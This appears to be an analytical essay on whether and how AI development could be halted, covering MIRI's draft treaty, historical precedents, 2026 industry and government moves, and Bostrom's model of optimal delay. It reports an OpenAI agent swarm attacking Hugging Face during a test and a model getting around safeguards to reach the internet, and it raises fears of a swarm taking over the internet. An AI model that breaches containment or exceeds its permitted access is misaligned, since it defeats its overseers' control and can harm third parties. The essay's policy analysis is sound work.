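Scher and colleagues conclude that a lasting ban must cover research as well as chips. They call this controversial and "normally a bad idea", but see no alternative. Steady algorithmic progress would make a compute cap ineffective within years, and a single discovery could do so with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. A different approach to AI might need so little compute that no cap would restrict it.

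The draft treaty restricts research into methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research into better AI chips, how to manufacture them, and ways to train large models outside monitored facilities. The technical body would decide which of this research could continue under supervision and which to ban. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. They could still develop AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, if the work did not advance general abilities.

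Advocates of a ban accept that some people might evade it. *Why a research ban?*, a page on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might share results underground. But it predicts that a ban on publishing new algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations", and leaves the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

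Whether that would be enough depends on how progress responds to effort. Suppose efficiency triples every year before the ban and a dangerous capability needs 100 times the permitted compute. In the middle column below, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to research effort. In the last column, it is proportional to the square root of effort, as it might be if researchers now duplicate much of each other's work, so a tenth of the effort would still produce about a third of the progress.

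| Research effort that continues | Cap lasts (proportional) | Cap lasts (square root) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42 years | 13 years |
| 5% | 84 years | 19 years |
| 1% | 419 years | 42 years |

For the cap to last 74 years, effort would have to stay below about 6 per cent in the proportional case, which is well within Scher's range, and below about 0.3 per cent in the square-root case, which is far outside it. The ban could hold up better than either column suggests, because ideas get harder to find and people working in secret would have fewer chips and colleagues. It could hold up much worse if AI systems took over the work of the researchers who had stopped.

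### Objections to a research ban

Many people doubt that governments could enforce such a ban, but its defenders reply that few people can advance the most capable AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that thousands or tens of thousands of people would be worth monitoring. Inspectors could interview these people, work inside their companies, and use software to screen their code. Scher and colleagues list 28 such measures. Against secret projects, they have most confidence in intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Governments could reward whistleblowers, as the American securities regulator does by paying informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests using suppliers' records and inspecting how data centres are built.

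Scher thinks the hardest problem is data centres that inspectors don't know about, and he is unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban. A secret project currently needs skilled people as well as chips, and a government that recruited many leading researchers would find it hard to hide their absence. If AI could do the research, a secret project would need only the chips.

Scher and colleagues designed the treaty to take effect before that point. They wrote that, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. AI is doing a growing share of Anthropic's research, which makes that assumption less secure, but this doesn't show that a small hidden cluster could make much progress. If one could, inspectors might have to check how AI was being used even on small clusters.

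A research ban would also restrict what people may study, teach and publish. Under MIRI's draft, officials could question scientists and track their employment, even those who work only in neighbouring fields. Scher warns that governments could abuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues answer that the present race carries a greater risk of tyranny, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, could gain unrivalled power. This answer is reasonable for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is many decades away could fairly object that scientists would lose freedoms now to prevent a distant danger.

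Useful work would suffer too. A method that makes general-purpose AI cheaper to train may also make a medical model cheaper. Reviewers often can't tell in advance what research will lead to, so they would have to block some harmless projects or allow some dangerous ones. Scher and colleagues hope for negligible damage outside AI. That seems optimistic, because they propose restricting chip manufacturing, and factories use some of the same processes to make chips for phones. The ban could even slow alignment research, because researchers could not train more capable models to test their methods on.

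### How long would governments keep a ban in force?

A ban must survive politically as well as technically. If it has the same chance p of collapsing every year, the probability that it lasts n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. A ban that began in 2030 would need to last 70 years to reach 2100.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 30 years | Lasts 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 74% | 49% |
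| 2% | 90% | 55% | 24% |
| 5% | 77% | 21% | 3% |

Even with a 1 per cent yearly risk of collapse, which would be very low for an agreement between rivals, a ban would have only about an even chance of lasting until 2100. For a 90 per cent chance, the risk would have to be about 0.15 per cent a year. MIRI's draft depends in particular on the United States and China. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaving in any year, the yearly risk would be almost 2 per cent, and the ban would have about a 24 per cent chance of lasting 70 years.

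The yearly risk of the ban failing would probably change over time. It might be highest at the start, when AI companies still have money and influence and inspectors are still learning their job. If the risk were 5 per cent a year for the first ten years and 1 per cent after that, the ban would have a 33 per cent chance of lasting 70 years. Support could grow as investors put their money elsewhere and compliance became routine. Scher and colleagues also expect monitoring to become easier, and think secure monitoring devices that fit on the chips themselves could realistically be developed in two to five years.

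There are also reasons to expect the risk to rise. Better algorithms would let more countries and groups build dangerous AI, and each government might fear that a rival was about to do so. Barnett expects restraint to become harder if society grows dependent on AI or if power spreads beyond the United States and China, and a war between the two could end cooperation. A generation that had never seen an AI disaster might also question why it was giving up the benefits. If the risk was 1 per cent a year for 35 years and 5 per cent a year for the next 35, the ban would have only a 12 per cent chance of lasting the full 70 years.

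Uncertainty about a ban's yearly risk of failing makes it more likely to last a long time than the average risk suggests. Suppose a ban is equally likely to be sturdy, with a 1 per cent risk of failing each year, or fragile, with a 5 per cent risk. A constant risk at the average of 3 per cent would give it a 12 per cent chance of lasting 70 years. The correct figure is 26 per cent, because nearly all of the chance comes from the possibility that the ban is sturdy. If it survived its first 30 years, people could be about 78 per cent confident that it was sturdy.

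A treaty of unlimited duration can still end. The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, 32 years after signing it. If a ban collapsed late in the century, there might be too little time left for anyone to cross the threshold by 2100, although chips and methods accumulated during the ban would shorten the wait. A secret project could also cross the threshold while the ban was still in force. The probability that a ban prevents an intelligence explosion this century could therefore be higher or lower than the probability that it lasts until 2100.

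### A permanent ban, a conditional ban or a short pause?

The main advocates of a ban do not ask for a permanent one. MIRI's draft treaty has no expiry date, but Scher and colleagues want it to last only until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. Their possible conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, expert agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They also suggest limiting any further development to a single project under global monitoring. They cite a public statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, that called for a prohibition until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe and strong public support for building it. Miotti also calls for a prohibition in an essay in Persuasion. He gives no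 conditions there for ending it, but part of his argument is that no technical solution is in sight.

A short pause would be much easier to sustain. Even with a 5 per cent yearly risk of collapse, a five-year pause would have a 77 per cent chance of lasting its full length, and a compute cap might hold for that long with few limits on research. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might substantially reduce the danger but doubt that it would be enough. A pause that short would almost certainly delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent one this century.

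Advocates also disagree about how to begin. Barnett recommends not halting AI development now but taking steps that would make a later halt possible, such as tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against starting with only these steps, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer in time.

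A conditional ban could become permanent in practice. Its conditions include confidence that alignment methods would work on superintelligence, which researchers may be unable to gain without building the more capable systems that the ban forbids. Governments that benefited from the existing order could also keep demanding more proof. Under MIRI's draft agreement, either the United States or China could veto an amendment to end the ban, although the other could then withdraw.

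Advocates of a conditional ban would want it to end if its conditions were met, possibly long before 2100. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that the ban collapses and a 2 per cent chance that governments lift it because its conditions have been met. The ban would then have only a 12 per cent chance of still being in force after 70 years, but if it ended, there would be about a two-thirds chance that it had ended in the way its advocates wanted.

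## How likely are governments and companies to impose a halt?

A treaty could hold the world below the self-improvement threshold only if governments adopted it, and no government has come close to doing so. Earlier attempts to restrain dangerous or unpopular technologies give a rough idea of when such efforts succeed. The actions of AI companies and governments in 2026 are more direct evidence of how they would treat AI.

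### How people held back other technologies

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued in a 2022 essay that people often decline to pursue technologies that look very useful or profitable. She and her colleagues study these cases as "resisted technological temptations". The cases show that lucrative technologies don't always get built, but we can't use them to estimate how often restraint works, because they exclude attempts that failed. In 1899, for example, a group of governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. Several major powers refused to renew the promise in 1907, and air raids were common in the First World War.

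Nuclear power is the best example of a valuable industry that stalled. No American utility began building a reactor between 1979 and 2012, though many finished those they had already started. Regulators kept adding safety requirements, though they had not set out to end nuclear power. Costs rose, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island hardened public opposition. In the terms used here, the obstacle was largely accidental. It also did not extend to France, which built most of its reactors in those years, or to China, which later built dozens.

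Biologists imposed a much shorter pause on themselves. In July 1974 a group of leading researchers asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules seven months later, and the American government soon made similar rules a condition of its research funding. There is no good evidence that anyone broke the pause. But the pause covered only some experiments, and officials relaxed the rules within a few years when the feared harms did not appear.

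Restraint on editing human embryos has lasted longer. Dozens of countries forbid doctors to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and most scientists in the field oppose it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. CRISPR, the most convenient editing tool, dates only from 2012, so this restraint has lasted less than two decades since editing became easy.

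Opponents of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, have held back research without a general ban. Harvard researchers cancelled a small balloon test in Sweden in 2021 after Indigenous and environmental groups objected, and they later abandoned the project. Public disapproval did not stop an American start-up from releasing sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico without asking the government, which responded by announcing a ban.

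The worst failure was the 1972 convention banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people for about two decades. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet Union could cheat on a huge scale and hide it even after a deadly accident.

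Nuclear arms control has limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons more successfully than the number of weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today, thanks to inspections, export controls, alliances and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built weapons outside the treaty, the older nuclear powers kept theirs, and the world's stockpile reached about 70,000 warheads in 1986. A halt to AI would be harder in one respect, because it would have to bind the leaders in AI as well as everyone else. It would be easier in another, because nobody yet has the technology it would forbid, and a country can copy a proven invention far more easily than it can produce a new one.

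### Which features predict restraint?

The table gives a rough score for each technology on four features that should affect restraint.

| Technology | Commercial value | Military value | Visibility of a breach | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Unproven | Some | Low | A small field of laboratories |
| Human embryo editing | Modest | Little | Low until a birth | Many laboratories and clinics |
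| Solar geoengineering | Little | Little | High at full scale | Many countries |
| Nuclear power | High | Little | High | Dozens of countries |
| Biological weapons | None | Uncertain | Very low | Dozens of countries |
| Nuclear weapons | None | Very high | Moderate | Dozens of countries |
| AI near the threshold | Very high | Very high | High for large data centres, low for research | A few companies, mostly in two countries |

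Restraint came most easily where little money or power was at stake. When a weapon had high military value, governments limited its spread but kept their own. Low visibility made cheating easy. These patterns fit common sense, but we can't separate the effect of one feature from another using seven hand-scored rows.

AI's value makes a halt less likely. Nuclear power stalled despite its value, but utilities could burn coal or gas instead and sell the same electricity. AI companies have no such substitute for better models, and neither do armies that expect their enemies to use them.

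A halt to AI development in the United States could also slow it in other countries. Innovation in most industries is concentrated in a few places, and when regulation crushes one of them, the work often doesn't move elsewhere. But AI researchers can work remotely, and anyone with a copy of a model can send it abroad in hours.

A halt would also have to last the 74 years until 2100, which is longer than the precedents have lasted. The main treaties on nuclear and biological weapons have been in force for a little over 50 years, and there have been serious violations.

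### From a dropped pledge to a call for slower progress

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. By June it was calling for an option to pause, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the American government to require tests for dangerous abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). These positions are consistent if Anthropic had decided that a pause is worthwhile only if its rivals must pause too.

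In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. The incident made a slowdown more attractive to AI companies, and OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood that month to a yellow flag in a Formula 1 race, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Siegler admits that the comparison fails in an important way, because no formal agreement required anyone to slow down. "Pacing the frontier", the title of a public letter, had become the usual name for slowing down.

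*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly agents could behave. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. In 2023 an open letter had asked AI companies to pause, but no major company did. Amodei had seen little point in the letter because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now thought that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

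Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei also said that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed almost at once that frontier AI development needed pacing, and Elon Musk of xAI supported the idea. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disagreed, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese-language account of the dispute. President Trump was also sceptical.

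OpenAI soon paused again. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI wanted to fix that specific containment failure, which is a much narrower aim than keeping AI below the threshold.

On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*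 (Cappelletti, 2026). Employees of several AI companies endorsed the bill.

Later in September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump on internal and external safety audits. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and that Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

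In the same month, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said its aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways to test models, keep human judgement in control and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). The channel could help the two governments react to an accident, but none of these aims would slow either country's research.

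### What followed by the end of the year

Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On the same trip, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" and opposed "any form of globalist regulation". His opposition makes a treaty like the one MIRI has drafted unlikely.

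On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to alignment and security, and planned to move more than 100 others. Smaller experiments continued, so the company will make up some of the lost time. It may extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

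In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and general limits on the pace of the frontier. Under his proposal, regulators could block the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He favours capability thresholds over caps on computing power but does not specify any values, and he describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first, and because he believes that AI could bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely.

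A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before moving to the next capability level. OpenAI suggests measuring a model's level by perplexity, a score for how well the model predicts text, although OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories calculate the score differently. The proposal gives the government no definite role and sets no penalties. It would also do little to keep the world below the threshold, since AI could cross it and advance well past human level before reaching such a limit.

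Supporters of a ban found all this too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar's reply that AI too powerful for people to control must be banned. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that in December Sanders called AI a national emergency and said he would reintroduce his bill in January, when the new Congress meets. It adds that regulators would struggle to decide when gains across many abilities amount to superintelligence.

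### Which of these steps bind anyone?

| Step | Whom it binds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses | One company each, by its own choice | Delays some training by weeks |
| Embedded evaluators | Companies that volunteer | Lets outsiders check safety practices |
| White House accord | Nobody by law | Encourages audits |
| US–China dialogue | Nobody | Shares warnings and test methods |
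| Amodei's five principles | Nobody unless Congress acts | Could block particular models |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Nobody unless it becomes law | Would ban superintelligence in the United States |
| State laws such as California's SB 53 | Large developers | Requires safety plans and incident reports |
| Export controls on chips | Companies that sell to China | Slows Chinese developers |

Only the measures in the last two rows are already law, and neither requires anyone to stop. The voluntary steps can also turn out weaker in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in, but thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says the companies have not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property.

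Amodei's speed limit is the closest thing to a deliberate obstacle that a leading company supports. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. Under it, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop later frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version.

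The wait would have a small effect at the current pace. Suppose a company takes four months to turn one frontier model into the next and can make no progress while it waits. A 14-day wait would cut its pace to about 90 per cent of normal, and a 90-day wait would cut it to 57 per cent. With the 90-day wait, four years of progress would take seven, so a crossing that would have come in 2030 would still come well before 2100. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models during the wait.

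A waiting period would matter more once an explosion had begun. Rounds of improvement might then take only days, but a 60-day minimum wait between rounds would allow at most six a year. Progress could keep accelerating only if each round brought a bigger gain than the last. To work, though, the rule would have to cover every capable developer, and a regulator would have to know which model had done which piece of research.

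### Measures that slow AI for other reasons

Local opposition and crowded power grids have already stopped data centres. Singapore approved no new ones from 2019 to 2022, largely because of the electricity they use. Amsterdam imposed a one-year pause in 2019, and Ireland's grid operator later stopped accepting most new applications around Dublin. Developers responded by building elsewhere. Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, became one of the busiest data-centre markets in Asia.

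A national moratorium would be harder to escape than a local one. Sanders and other lawmakers proposed one for new AI data centres in the United States earlier in 2026. Even if it passed, existing data centres would keep running, their owners could install better chips, and manufacturers could send the remaining chips abroad. It would slow American companies most if it lasted for years and other countries adopted similar rules. People who object to noise, water use or higher electricity bills have no particular reason to want such a long and widespread halt, and many of them would be satisfied if the data centre were built in another county.

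The United States uses export controls to slow China's AI development by restricting its access to advanced chips, though it has licensed some sales, including Nvidia's H200. Amodei wants tighter controls and limits on China's remote use of foreign data centres. The controls might make a halt easier, because a country with a longer lead can slow down and still be ahead. But they also give China a reason to doubt that an American proposal to limit chips everywhere is about safety.

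### Competition makes a lasting halt improbable

Each company and government has a reason to continue if it expects the others to do so. Lotz reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that slowing down would put them at a competitive disadvantage. If they agreed to slow down together, a court might treat the agreement as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A lasting halt by the companies alone therefore looks very unlikely.

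Investors may be less of an obstacle than expected. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market less than two weeks before it announced its delay, and its shares rose 16 per cent on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence of investor support, because the company also joined a major share index and received a favourable broker's rating that day. Still, each new model costs more than the last, so a slower race could bring profits sooner. Investors would surely feel differently about a halt lasting decades, since they value these companies for their expected progress.

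The most common objection to an American halt is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this is less likely than many people think, at least if the United States slows down rather than halts. It estimates that Chinese companies are 6 or 7 months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each model for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power might also shrink the lead less than one would guess, because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute.

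This argument supports a slowdown much better than a halt. If American companies stopped altogether, Chinese companies could catch up using what the Americans had already published. Their progress would then slow because they would have nobody to follow, but it would not stop. An American government that wanted to keep its lead could therefore accept a slowdown but refuse a halt. To agree to a halt, it would need China to join, and the Soviet biological weapons programme is a good reason to doubt an agreement without strong inspections. Thezvi replies that the United States has a large enough lead, and enough other ways to restrain China, that this objection should not settle the matter. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it.

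### A visible accident could change politics quickly

Political attitudes can change faster than we would predict from current incentives. Within months of the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany's government decided to close all the country's reactors, whose lives it had recently extended. Japan shut down all of its reactors for a time. Both countries were rich and had large industries at stake, and Germany was thousands of miles from the accident.

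The attack on Hugging Face was much smaller. No one was hurt, and Amodei calls the economic damage minimal. But within three months, two leading companies had endorsed slower progress, members of Congress had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and the world's two strongest AI powers had agreed to talk about it. An accident that killed thousands would put far more pressure on governments. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute, told VOA that deadly mistakes in military AI will keep happening until a catastrophic one "forces everyone to reconsider".

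The American midterm elections could also help supporters of strict rules. Democrats will control Congress from January, and the Associated Press reports that some sceptical Republicans may join them, though it expects them to struggle. Critics suspect AI companies want rules that would burden their smaller competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the companies could control the result, because business loses influence over an issue as voters come to care more about it. If he is right, public anger after an accident could produce rules much stricter than any Amodei or Altman has proposed.

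But an accident might not lead to a halt, or the halt might not spread beyond one country. After Fukushima, China suspended approvals for new reactors but resumed them the next year. Japan began restarting its reactors in 2015. Governments might respond to an AI disaster with better security and stricter tests, as OpenAI did after its own incidents. If they blamed a foreign attack, they might even speed up their military programmes. An accident could also prompt a halt only if people knew about it. A government that lost control of an AI in a secret laboratory would have the same motive to lie as Soviet officials had after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

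### What are the odds?

Forecasters have often estimated when powerful AI will arrive but have published few probabilities for a halt. Reporters mostly describe the odds in words, as Cappelletti does in giving the Sanders–Casar bill "long odds". He wrote that before the midterm elections, but Trump can still veto any bill until his term ends in January 2029. Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, and the Senate needs a two-thirds majority to approve a treaty. An American halt before 2029 would therefore almost certainly require Trump to change his mind or many Republicans to turn against him.

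We can roughly estimate the chance of a halt by starting with the chance of a visible disaster. A halt here means that, before anyone crosses the threshold, the United States and China both legally forbid companies to train more capable models for at least a year. The table combines the chance of a major AI accident before the threshold with the chance that it would lead to such a halt, and assumes a 1 per cent chance of a halt if no accident happens. All the inputs are guesses.

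| Chance of a major accident first | Chance that it leads to a halt | Overall chance of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 2% |
| 40% | 15% | 7% |
| 60% | 40% | 24% |

The middle row seems the most reasonable. A major accident is quite possible, given how agents behaved in 2026, but past disasters have rarely made rival powers give up a valuable technology together. The last row would be more plausible if the accident harmed both countries and investigators could show that more capable models would cause more harm.

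Measures weaker than a halt are much more likely. Companies have already paused training for weeks at a time and will probably do so again. A federal law that lets regulators block particular models has a fair chance of passing within a few years, since Anthropic wants one and Democrats will control Congress.

All these odds depend on how soon the world would otherwise cross the threshold. If it would do so by 2030, governments have only a few years to negotiate, and for much of that time the American president will be someone who opposes international regulation of AI. If it would take until 2060, several generations of leaders will have the chance to impose a halt, probably after seeing more accidents.

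## Would people alive today gain or lose from delay?

Anything that holds back superintelligence, such as a chip shortage, a war or a treaty, postpones both its benefits and its dangers. For people alive today, the main benefit is medicine that could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, and the main danger is a catastrophe that kills everyone. A delay would mean that some people die before the medicine arrives, but it might save others by giving alignment researchers more time to make the catastrophe less likely.

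Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs the gains and losses from delay on a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who already exist. On this view, human extinction would be terrible because it would kill more than eight billion people, but not because it would prevent future generations from existing. Much of Bostrom's earlier work did count future generations. "Astronomical Waste" (2003), for example, found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

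Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether, and when, to have a dangerous operation. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because a person who refuses to play stays alive, whereas people who forgo superintelligence will still die, about 170,000 of them a day worldwide.

### Launching now or never

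Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If it is launched, he assumes medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. At that constant risk, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

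If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

So x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6 per cent. But if superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom claims only that, on these assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97 per cent. He has told critics that it would be misleading to call such a risk acceptable based on this model. The model ignores how the gains are distributed, the possibility that people value each extra year less than the last, and the option of launching later at a lower risk. The 97 per cent figure is also a risk of extinction, not of misalignment. Bostrom thinks a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone,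 in which case the highest tolerable risk of misalignment would be even higher.

### What must a year's delay achieve?

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Suppose that launching today would carry a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone. On average, a fifth of the people who die during a year's delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway, so the delay deprives about 50 million people of the long lives they would have had. Each percentage point by which the delay reduces the risk saves about 82 million people on average. People alive today therefore gain overall only if the delay cuts the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points, from 20 per cent to below 19.4.

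In general, if p is the risk of catastrophe and m is the share of people who die each year, the reduction in p must exceed m(1 − p)/(1 − m). The table applies this formula to other levels of risk.

| Risk of catastrophe now | Cut needed if 0.75% die each year | Cut as a share of the risk | Cut needed if 2.5% die each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.72 points | 14% | 2.4 points |
| 20% | 0.60 points | 3% | 2.1 points |
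| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.8% | 1.3 points |
| 80% | 0.15 points | 0.2% | 0.5 points |

The last column uses the death rate in Bostrom's models. He gives everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, because that produces an average of 40 more years of life. The actual risk is low for the young and high for the old, and the world's population is fairly young. His models therefore overstate deaths in the next few years more than threefold.

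The calculation counts every death equally because it assumes that everyone who survives a successful launch gains a very long life. On that assumption, an 85-year-old who dies during the delay loses about as many years as a child would. If medicine gave people only 20 more years, someone who died waiting would lose those 20 years, while the average person would lose 60 in a catastrophe. With a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, the cut in risk needed to justify the delay would then fall to about 0.2 percentage points. If superintelligence brought no medical benefit, waiting would cause no extra deaths, and almost any reduction in risk would justify it.

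### How long should people wait?

In Bostrom's next model, people can choose a launch date while safety researchers reduce the risk by a fixed proportion g each year. Let p be the risk at the start, r be −ln(1 − g), and m₀ and m₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after

(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)] years,

or immediately if this is negative. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. A 50 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year then justifies a wait of 9.4 years. If the risk halves each year, 3.9 years are enough, because most of the danger soon disappears. If it falls by only 1 per cent a year, waiting achieves too little, and it is best to launch at once.

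Bostrom then adds more considerations one at a time. The table gives the best length of delay in each case, using figures from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Model | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | 8 months | 9.4 years | None | 14.3 years |
| Adding a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
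| Also making later life twice as good | None | 6.7 years | None | 27.1 years |
| Also giving extra years diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

With a discount rate of 3 per cent, a year of life counts for less the further away it is, and a year a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. This reduces the 1,400 years to the equivalent of 33, and the 40 years to 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. The 97 per cent figure therefore depends on giving full weight to years of life centuries away.

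Making later life twice as good raises that limit to 72 per cent and shortens the waits, but the effect levels off because people also lose more if the launch goes wrong. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year and people discount at 3 per cent, waiting is better than launching at once whenever the risk is above about 34 per cent, however good life would be afterwards.

If life after the wait is good enough, a higher discount rate shortens the best wait instead of lengthening it, because impatient people want the better life sooner. With a 50 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, doubling the discount rate from 1.5 to 3 per cent lengthens the best wait from 10.4 years to 11.3 if life afterwards is no better, but shortens it from 7.7 years to 6.7 if life afterwards is twice as good.

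To model diminishing value, Bostrom raises the number of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. Doubling those years then makes a life only 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would refuse a coin toss between doubling them and dying at once. This makes the best waits moderately longer, but the risk at the end of them is still high. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, it is still 21 per cent on the best date.

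The death rate matters as much as any of these changes. If it is 0.75 per cent rather than Bostrom's 2.5 per cent, the formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of 8 months for a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year. The right wait is probably a little shorter, because today's population would age in the meantime. People alive now could therefore gain from a delay of several years at levels of risk where Bostrom's figures imply a delay of a few months.

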